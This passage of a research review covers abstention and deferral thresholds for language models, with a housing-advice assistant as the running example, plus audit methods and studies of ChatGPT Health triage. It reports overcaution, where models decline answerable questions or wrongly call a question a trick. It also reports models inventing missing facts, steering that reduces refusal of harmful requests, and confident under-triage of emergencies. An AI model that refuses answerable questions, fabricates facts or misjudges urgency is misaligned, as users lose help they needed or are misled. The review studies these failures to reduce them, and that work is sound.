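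Zong and colleagues tested commercial models, including GPT-5 mini, with a prompt in which they asked for a confidence score, stated the points for each outcome, and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The standard version offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions instead of 97%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 36%. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25%.

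The reward for abstaining influenced GPT-5 mini's decisions, but the model was not calculating which choice would earn more points. Under the standard points, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 70%. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, it should answer only when that chance exceeds 99.4%. Yet GPT-5 mini withheld about the same share of its wrong answers, 47% compared with 48%. When the reward for abstaining rose to 40 points instead, the share rose to 78%. With that reward, the best policy is to abstain on every question, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right.

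This prompt can still be useful to an operator who measures its effects. At the same coverage, it led to a lower error rate than a threshold on stated confidence for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, and a slightly higher one for GPT-5 mini (36% versus 32%).

### Training a model to abstain

Fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" is the oldest of the common training methods. The developer first asks the model a set of training questions, then replaces the target answers with an abstention for those it doesn't know. R-Tuning is one such method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that the labels describe one version of the model. If further training changes what the model knows, the developer has to ask the questions again.

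Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current answers during training. The TruthRL method gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These rewards favour answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, by Kalai and colleagues' formula. A developer who wants a more cautious model could raise the penalty for wrong answers, but in practice models trained this way tend to answer a similar share of questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the share TruthRL answered barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

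They also tested whether such training teaches a model when to abstain. Answering fewer questions lowers the error rate by itself, so they compared methods at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. Across three open models and three sets of questions, TruthRL had a lower average error rate than the original model with an external threshold for withholding answers. This advantage came from better answers rather than from better choices about when to abstain. The original model would have got 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong, but semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, selected questions to withhold equally well.

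Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added an external threshold based on a probe of the models' internal activity. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this one's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. Its lead over TruthRL was modest, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Being able to change the threshold without retraining the model matters more to an operator.

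Moon tried to produce this flexibility through training. One version of OLMo 3 learned from examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the prompt. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the more permissive threshold of 0.3, which was not in its training. A version trained on four thresholds behaved more sensibly, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But both versions answered more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. This is a serious weakness, since a housing operator might well add such a line to make replies easier to read.

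In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model learns to give its right answers higher confidence scores than its wrong ones, and an outside threshold still makes the decision. During training, a program collects a batch of *N* answers to different questions and ranks them by the model's stated confidence, from 1 for the lowest to *N* for the highest. An answer with rank *r* gets the weight

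α = 1/*N* + 1/(*N* − 1) + … + 1/(*N* − *r* + 1)

The reward is α for a right answer and −α for a wrong one, where α is a weight that rises with the answer's confidence rank in its batch. In a batch of four, the weights from lowest to highest confidence are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. A wrong answer loses about eight times as much at the highest rank as at the lowest, so the model does best by being most confident when it is right. Luo and colleagues report a better trade-off between coverage and errors than with training for correctness or for calibration. Since the reward depends only on the order of the confidence scores, the operator still needs checked answers to choose the threshold.

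### Questions that lack a necessary fact

Most of these experiments use questions that have a known answer. The tenant's question lacked one because the deadline depends on where she lives, which the assistant did not know. The benchmark AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions they should decline, including ones with missing context, false premises or unknowable answers. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in evaluations of this kind, even frontier models often answer such questions, and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem.

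Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, report newer results on AbstentionBench's mathematics, history and science questions. They tested small open reasoning models from the Qwen3 family, so the figures are weak evidence about the best commercial models. A reply counted as correct if it solved an answerable question or abstained on an unanswerable one. Qwen3-4B scored 63.0%, and a two-sentence instruction to abstain when a question is unanswerable raised this to 77.8%.

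When Qwen3-4B identified a missing fact in its reasoning, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. One question asked for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but left out the rate for the first minutes. The model typically noted in its reasoning that the rate was missing, then invented one.

Li and Gu trained the model on this single payphone question. They gave a copy of the model the two-sentence instruction, then adjusted the original, without the instruction, to match the copy's word probabilities. After ten updates, the AbstentionBench score was 83.3%. When they put the missing rate back into the question and repeated the training, the improvement disappeared. The next table covers their full test of 744 questions, which includes further mathematics problems.

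| Qwen3-4B | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| With instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on one question | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

Training raised the score by 39.1 percentage points on unanswerable questions and lowered it by 3.5 on answerable ones, so it improves the overall score only if more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable. In Li and Gu's test, more than half were. If a wrong answer does more harm than an unnecessary abstention, the training is worthwhile even when a smaller share of questions is unanswerable.

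### What happens inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues investigated why models answer questions despite internal signs that they should not. They measured whether a model, just before its first word, leaned towards an opening such as "The answer is" or "Insufficient evidence". Across ten open models, this measure distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

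The researchers then traced this preference to a small group of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, while others in later layers pushed it towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the earlier effect. A small classifier using signals from these components was right about whether to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points more often than the model, and it cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

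Kumaran and colleagues showed that low internal confidence also causes a model to abstain. They used a technique called activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. They found the average difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model was working. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% with lowered confidence to 53.7% with raised confidence, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

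### Over-abstention

A model that abstains too readily withholds answers that people could have used. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) measures this with the over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. It also reports the abstention rate on questions the model should decline. AbstentionBench instead uses precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. Precision also depends on how many unanswerable questions the test contains.

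Simple instructions can make models decline far too many questions. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the PopQA questions. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and withheld 53% of its correct answers. At that rate, the housing assistant would withhold about 490 of its 920 correct drafts a day.

Steering has the same side effect. Itai and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as whether a question about the film *Casino Royale* gave the year. Steering Qwen3-4B towards abstention made it decline more of the ambiguous questions, but also more of the clear ones.

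Lim and colleagues found that the effect extends to questions unlike those used to create it. They derived a steering direction from question-answering data that included passages lacking the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. Steering models along this direction made them abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions they had previously answered.

An overcautious reply can also be false. Lim and colleagues asked the steered models who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but Gemma 3 answered that it was a trick question and that neither man had children. If the housing assistant wrongly told a tenant that there was no filing deadline, she could lose her claim just as easily as if it had given her the wrong date.

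An operator might try to correct a model that abstains too often by steering it away from abstention. When Lim and colleagues did this, the models also refused harmful requests less often, answering between 72% and 100% of those in the test.

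## Testing a threshold when questions, users or models change

Suppose the housing operator has raised its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, the lowest value that passed its test against a 3% error target. The test's guarantee depends on the questions and the system staying the same. In use, tenants may start asking about a new benefit, parliament may amend a deadline, or the supplier may replace the model. The error rate above the threshold can then change even if the threshold stays at 0.95.

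### How a tested threshold fails

One reason a threshold can fail is that the mix of questions changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of thresholds set for a 10% error limit on science questions, with equal shares of easy, medium and hard ones. When half the questions were hard, the error rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% in ordinary random splits of the data. The average error rate was 9.9%, so many of the breaches were small. The researchers had used the model's own scores to decide which questions were hard, which exaggerates the effect. When they used another model's scores, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

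A threshold can also fail on the same questions if a given score no longer corresponds to the same chance of error. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the error rate among its accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold using answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. A more formally worded prompt hardly changed the error rate. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt edit is harmless just because it looks minor.

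*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that some hosted services may change a model's weights without showing a new version number. An operator can check for these updates by sending the model the same few hundred questions every week and comparing the answers and scores. The same test can also reveal the effects of changes to the document index. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents in the search results caused a model to abandon correct answers.

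Thresholds sometimes still work after a change. In tests of *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, 19 of 20 thresholds kept omissions within a 15% limit when moved from one dataset to another. They had kept omissions well below the limit on the original data, which left room for deterioration. But *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that a similar guarantee frequently failed when the calibration data came from a different source, as Moon's threshold did when it moved from TriviaQA to PopQA. A safety margin helps, but only a test on the new questions can show whether it is large enough.

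### Less evidence, similar confidence

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) kept the questions fixed and changed the evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, using up to 18 still frames from each video, and stated its confidence in each answer. Without a threshold, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. Adding a threshold reduced errors as intended. At 0.71, the model answered 63.7% of the questions and got 9.4% of those wrong, and at 0.92 it answered 17.3% and got 1.9% of those wrong.

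Ortiz then repeated the test with only six frames from each video. At the 0.71 threshold the error rate was 9.3%, almost the same as before, while coverage fell to 53.7%. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9. The average probability of the chosen option, which Ortiz measured with a separate prompt, rose slightly from 0.870 to 0.876.

Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much evidence it has. This is probably right, but Ortiz acknowledges that six frames often contain enough to answer the question. Without a threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so only a small drop in confidence would be expected. An operator with a 10% limit would have stayed within it.

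The results for each type of question are more worrying. The table shows the counts for 100 questions of each type at a threshold of 0.71.

| Question type | Answered, 18 frames | Wrong | Answered, 6 frames | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (what, who, where) | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |
| Temporal (order of events) | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Causal (why, how) | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| All | 191 | 18 | 161 | 15 |

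With fewer frames, the model answered fewer temporal and causal questions and made fewer errors on them. It answered just as many descriptive questions, and its errors on them rose from six to 11. That increase could easily be chance, but the table shows how a steady overall error rate can hide a problem with one type of question.

### Specialist questions and amended law

Larger failures occur in text. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence scores that work on ordinary medical questions also work on specialist ones. The study used the scores to decide when a model should search for documents, but deferral also requires scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. The scores of the open model Qwen2.5-32B had an AUROC of 0.78 on licensing-exam questions but only 0.51, close to guessing, on specialist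 questions. None of five correction methods noticeably raised the specialist result.

That model answered only 15% of the specialist questions correctly, when guessing would give 10%, so few of its correct answers were more than lucky guesses. Newer models were more accurate but not much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Qwen3.7-Plus got 57.5% of the specialist questions right, yet the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.87 on the exam questions to 0.61. AUROC also fell for three of the other four newer models, and for the fourth it was near chance on both sets. If the housing assistant's scores failed like this on eviction law, for example, raising the threshold would withhold right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The operator would have to refer all questions on that topic to a person or find another score.

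Amended law is harder to notice because the questions look the same as before. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German provisions that changed after November 2024. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination. Before 1 January 2025 the objection had to be in writing, so an email would have been invalid, but since then an email has been enough.

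The researchers chose models trained before the amendments. Without sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40% of the questions, although many had only two possible outcomes. The prompt included a sentence for the model to use when it lacked sufficient information, but the model never used it. It got 83% right when a program supplied only the provisions in force on the date in the question, and 47% with ordinary web search. Newer models will have been trained on these amendments but not on next year's.

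Prior and colleagues found that a model may give no sign of its own that the law has changed. They did not measure confidence scores, so their results don't show how many of the outdated answers a threshold would have stopped. An amendment also makes the calibration set outdated. If an expert marked "an email is not enough" as correct in 2024, a test that still uses that mark in 2025 will count a wrong answer as right.

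### Unequal effects on groups and languages

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that withholding uncertain answers can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, raising the threshold until the model answered half the items increased accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

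Confident errors often come from a misleading cue. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays may learn to rely on the tube. It will then give wrong answers with high confidence scores for patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has treated yet. Because the scores are high, raising the threshold does not stop these errors.

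With current language models, a single confidence threshold can cause more deferrals for speakers of some languages than for others. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, had decision models from three companies classify 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. GPT-6 Luna correctly recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.9 would send the Swahili and Javanese requests to a person even though the model had classified them correctly. When a model classified a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Translating the requests into English first reduced this gap to about one point.

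The same policy can also produce more wrong answers. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a system with a single threshold was tested on tweets in Oromo, a language new to it. It labelled 9.3% of them without human review, and only 34% of those labels were correct, about what guessing among three labels would give. With a separate threshold for Oromo, the system referred 97% of the tweets to humans.

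Separate thresholds make error rates more equal, but some users' questions are still referred to a human more often than others'. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested open models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. To make no more errors in the African languages than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions. The confidence scores were also much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.82 in English. This may be partly because the questions are harder for the models in those languages, since the scores were nearly as poor on the hardest English questions. Whatever the cause, a tenant who writes in Hausa waits longer because more of their questions go to a human.

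### A test plan

The housing operator can build these changes into its tests.

The operator should **split the questions by date**, for example by setting the threshold on questions from January to June and testing it on those from July to September. A random split would put similar questions from the same weeks in both sets and make the threshold seem to hold up over time better than it does. Experts should mark each answer under the law that applied to the tenant's case. The test should include recent amendments as well as older cases that the previous version of the law still governs.

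**Tests should include questions that the assistant cannot answer.** The operator can create these by removing the location from a question or taking the relevant page out of the index. In Demir's legal test, when the correct description of a case was missing, six language models still chose a wrong one for 38% to 86% of the items. The decision model Jev did so for only 30%, but it also abstained on 26% of the items that contained the correct description. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) recommends separate limits for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions. With one model, two thresholds met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold.

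Advisers can test cases near the threshold by writing several versions of each question whose draft scores between 0.93 and 0.97, with spelling mistakes or missing details, and counting how often the assistant's decision changes. The operator should also check how many scores lie just above the threshold. In Ortiz's test, raising the threshold from 0.63 to 0.71 reduced coverage from 88% to 64%, but raising it from 0.71 to 0.83 reduced coverage by less than one percentage point, because the model produced only a few different scores.

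**The operator should report results separately for each topic and group.** For small groups, it should also report the sample size and an upper bound on the error rate. If the assistant answered 40 test questions in Hausa without an error, its true error rate in that language could still be as high as 7%. The operator doesn't need to record users' ethnicity to run these tests, because it can ask native speakers to write the questions.

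### Four numbers to report

The table defines four measures of a threshold and applies them to the housing assistant's threshold of 0.95. The last column assumes that 18 of the assistant's 1,000 drafts are wrong because of an amendment. Sixteen of the 18 score above the threshold because the index still contains the old page, which supports the answer.

| Measure | Definition | In the test | After the amendment |
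|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions answered ÷ all questions | 700/1,000 = 70% | 700/1,000 = 70% |
| Accepted error rate | Wrong answers given ÷ all answers given | 12/700 = 1.7% | 28/700 = 4.0% |
| Missed deferrals | Wrong drafts answered ÷ all wrong drafts | 12/80 = 15% | 28/98 = 29% |
| Needless deferrals | Correct drafts deferred ÷ all correct drafts | 232/920 = 25% | 230/902 = 25% |

An answer to an unanswerable question should count as a wrong draft, even if the guess is right. To measure missed and needless deferrals, experts have to check the drafts the assistant withheld, so the operator has to keep them in the log.

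The amendment more than doubles the accepted error rate but doesn't change coverage or needless deferrals. An operator who tracked only how many questions went to advisers would not notice the increase in errors.

### Auditing accepted answers

After launch, advisers see the questions the assistant refers to them. If they also see the withheld drafts, they will find 68 wrong ones among each day's 300 referrals before the amendment and 70 afterwards. The other 16 new errors each day go straight to tenants, and complaints reveal some of them, but often only months later.

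The operator therefore has to audit a random sample of accepted answers. A program should pick them, since staff might choose the ones that look suspicious, and the adviser who checks an answer should not see its confidence score. The sample size depends on how small a change the operator wants to detect. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 2% and wants to notice a rise to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual approximation is

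*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is 0.02 and *p*₁ is 0.04. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 390 answers, and the operator should raise the alarm if 13 or more are wrong.

At eight audits a day, this takes seven weeks. In that time the assistant gives 34,300 answers, and an error rate of 4% produces almost 700 more wrong ones than a rate of 2%. Sixteen audits a day would halve the delay. Larger increases in the error rate can be detected sooner. Telling a rate of 10% from 2% takes about 40 audited answers, or five days at eight audits a day.

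If the operator checks the running total every day and reacts whenever it looks too high, the chance of a false alarm will exceed 5%. Methods designed for continuous monitoring account for these repeated checks. A random sample contains few answers on rare topics. If 50 of the 700 daily answers concern deadlines, eight random audits a day will cover only about 28 deadline answers in seven weeks. The operator can audit deadlines at a higher rate and weight the results when calculating the overall figure.

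Automatic monitoring can detect some changes faster and without experts. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared how often a decision model chose each option in its latest 50 decisions with how often it usually chose it. This caught 95% to 99% of the shifts in how often each option was correct. Monitors based on confidence or input content missed these shifts. For the housing assistant, a similar test would detect a surge in questions about evictions but not an amended deadline, because tenants would ask the same questions and receive the same answers as before.

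A system can also adjust its threshold continuously, using feedback on its answers. The method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this, and it kept the error rate close to its target when the questions changed from general knowledge to medicine, though it became less efficient. This approach suits tasks where the correct answer soon becomes known, because it needs accurate feedback. If a tenant clicks "helpful" below an answer that gives the wrong deadline, the threshold would move in the wrong direction.

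### When to set the threshold afresh

An operator should decide in advance which events require a new threshold.

| Event | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or method of scoring | Redraft and rescore the calibration questions, have experts mark the new drafts, and choose a new threshold |
| Unexplained change in the weekly test questions | Treat it as a new model |
| Amended law or a major change to the index | Correct the marks in the calibration set and defer the affected topic until it passes a new test |
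| New topic, region or language | Defer these questions until there are enough checked answers |
| Audit alarm | Raise the threshold or defer the affected topic immediately, then look for the cause |

After a model change, the operator can reuse the old questions but not the old marks, because the new model writes different answers. The operator can avoid an interruption by running the new model on real questions, without showing tenants the results, until experts have checked enough of its drafts.

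Setting a threshold for new questions takes a moderate number of checked answers. When Salem and colleagues moved a Llama model to a new set of questions with a 10% error limit, 25 checked questions gave no usable threshold, because even 25 correct answers can only show that the error rate is below about 11%. With 50 checked questions the model could answer 28% of the new set, and with 500 it could answer 70%. A stricter error limit requires more checked questions.

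Audited answers can help the operator choose a stricter threshold, because they include a random sample of the answers that would still pass it. They can't be used to evaluate a more permissive threshold, because the assistant never gave the additional answers it would allow. An operator who suspects that 0.95 has become too cautious, for example after a better model arrives, also has to check a random sample of deferred drafts.

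## Sending urgent cases to a person whatever the confidence

A tenant writes at nine in the evening that her landlord changed the locks while she was at work. The AI housing assistant drafts an answer saying that a landlord cannot evict anyone without a court order. The draft is correct and its confidence score is 0.98, above the threshold of 0.95, but the tenant is still locked out. An adviser could phone the landlord or find her a bed for the night.

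A confidence threshold lets this answer through because it only stops drafts with low confidence scores. Operators can add a danger rule, which sends the user to a person whenever the question contains certain signs of danger, whatever the score.

### When a correct answer is not enough

The cost rule for setting a threshold assumed that a correct answer leaves the user with no further loss. Suppose instead that it leaves a harm *D* that an adviser could have prevented. With *p* again the chance that the draft is correct, *W* the cost of a wrong answer, *R* the cost of a referral and *h* the advisers' error rate, the expected costs are:

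- answering: (1 − *p*) × *W* + *p* × *D*
- referring: *R* + *h* × *W*

If a wrong answer costs at least as much as a correct one, answering costs at least *D* whatever the value of *p*. Referral is therefore better at every level of confidence when *D* > *R* + *h* × *W*. If a wrong answer to the locked-out tenant costs £4,000, a referral costs £20, and advisers make mistakes 3% of the time, *R* + *h* × *W* is £140. A night in a hotel and a day's lost wages would probably cost more.

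The other reason for a danger rule is that models can be confidently wrong about urgency itself, as several of the studies below found.

For housing, the danger signs might include a lockout, bailiffs on their way, a court hearing within days, violence or a smell of gas. For health, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists chest pain, shortness of breath, severe allergic reactions and changes in mental state as reasons to seek care directly. A program can search for such phrases, but people describe the same danger differently. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that a chatbot sent one person to the emergency room for "the worst headache I've ever had". Another person described the same life-threatening condition without those words, and the chatbot suggested aspirin and staying at home. A language model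 can classify the question by meaning instead, but then the danger rule has its own error rate and threshold, even though it ignores confidence in the answer.

The two rules combine as follows:

| | Score above threshold | Score below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No danger sign | Answer | Ordinary referral |
| Danger sign | Urgent referral | Urgent referral |
| Facts missing that could reveal danger | Ask | Ask |

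The danger check should run first, on the question alone, so it works even if the search or the draft fails. While the user waits for a person, the system can show safety instructions that experts wrote in advance. The operator should leave the diverted questions out of the calibration set, because the threshold no longer applies to them.

### ChatGPT Health and 64 emergency responses

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it performs triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

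They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the 60 resulting vignettes, or short case descriptions, had 16 variants, covering every combination of two races, two genders, a friend or relative who did or did not play down the symptoms, and the presence or absence of a barrier to care. The chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency for each of the 960 variants.

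Three doctors had decided the right level in advance. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table shows the 480 responses to the other half, which had a single right level.

| Care needed | Responses | Right level | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
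| Emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

News reports focused on the last row. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Health failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that needed it. The exact figure is 33 of 64 responses, or 51.6%. The 64 responses come from only four vignettes, which describe either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in five of 32. In all 33 responses, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

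A peer reviewer objected that race, gender and the other variations had little effect on the results, so the chatbot had not really faced 960 separate tests. This is a serious problem for the emergency figure, because sixteen near-copies of one asthma case show that the chatbot consistently misjudges that case, but we learn little from them about other emergencies.

Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot sent all 128 of these patients to the emergency department. Adding them to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, but both rates depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users.

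The asthma responses are still worrying. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and in one version the measurements pointed to impending respiratory failure. The chatbot identified warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A danger rule for "inhaler not working" would have sent the case to a person without weighing one sign against another.

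A confidence threshold would have been of little use. The confidence ratings requested in the prompt averaged 79% for correct recommendations and 76% for wrong ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that this small difference was no longer significant once they allowed for some vignettes being harder than others.

Reassurance from other people also affected the recommendations, but only in borderline cases. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13% of responses, compared with 3% otherwise. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. A danger rule should therefore depend on the symptoms, even if a friend or relative says they are nothing serious.

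### Crisis messages that appeared unpredictably

When a user seems at risk of suicide, ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. Ramaswamy's team tested the banner on seven scenarios in which a patient describes suicidal thoughts. Each scenario had two versions, and each version had 16 variants, which produced 224 responses.

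The banner appeared in 41 of them, and 10 of the 14 vignettes never triggered it. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal laboratory results. In another scenario, it appeared more often with the laboratory results than without them.

Mount Sinai quotes the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, saying the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence that they were inconsistent is much stronger than the evidence that they were inverted. The banner appeared in 17% of responses when the patient had identified a method and in 20% when the patient had not. It appeared nearly always in the same two scenarios, so one more scenario could easily have reversed the order.

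A missing banner also didn't mean the chatbot dismissed the patient. In the main test, only one of 64 responses to the clear-cut psychiatric cases recommended too little urgency. But the banner gives a person in crisis a number to call immediately, so a laboratory result should never switch it off.

### OpenAI's reply and the effect of the answer format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and gave a misleading picture of real performance. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while the test required one recommendation from one message. The prompt did tell the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy's team argued that real patients give less complete information,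 so real performance was unlikely to be better.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format matters. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In their first study, five models chose the right level for 17 new scenarios 64% of the time under exam-style instructions and 70% when they replied freely to patient-style messages. The researchers then ran one asthma case 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four runs, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in free text. Two Claude models were right in every run in both formats.

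An early version of the paper, which contained only this study, concluded that natural conversation restores triage performance. The October 2026 version withdraws that as a general claim because the second study found otherwise. The second study gave six models the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and so on, in four formats. A doctor checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the same facts and urgency. Two language models converted the free-text answers into the four levels.

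| Wording of the message | Form of answer | Within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exact original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text was therefore slightly worse overall than the exact original prompt, and much worse on the four emergency vignettes, where its under-triage rate was close to the one reported in the news. Answering with a letter had caused the failures in the first study but mostly prevented them in the second.

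The scoring missed much of the advice in the free-text answers. Every free-text answer counted as under-triaging an emergency was scored as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but these answers usually advised being seen the same day. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The four-level scale has no level for same-day care, and the judging models were told to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice, such as when to go to the emergency department.

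In an automatic keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers made emergency care depend on a fact the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that neither format measures what would happen in a real conversation, and they call for tests with scripted replies to the model's questions.

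Some of the disagreement is about medicine. The doctor who audited a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient without measurements had to go to the emergency department immediately, and rated 20 of the 23 answers as safe. Only one doctor did the audit, and the sample was small and chosen to include difficult cases.

The paper gives good reason not to treat 51.6% as a general property of AI models, but it does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged one of the original versions of the four emergency vignettes. The experiment also generated a new answer for each format, so it cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the advice was scored.

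A conditional plan is safe only if the patient carries it out. Riddle describes an Oxford University study in which people consulted chatbots about medical scenarios and then chose what to do next, and only 43% chose correctly. OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT, and the participants were not really ill. Even so, an assistant would do better to turn the condition into a question, such as "What is your glucose reading?", and to send the patient to urgent care if they have no meter.

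OpenAI has continued to update the models. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that the company said GPT-5.5 Instant made "meaningful gains" in recognising when someone may need urgent care.

### Confident errors in psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric urgency is harder to measure. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes, divided equally among cases needing routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes, and a psychiatrist checked them.

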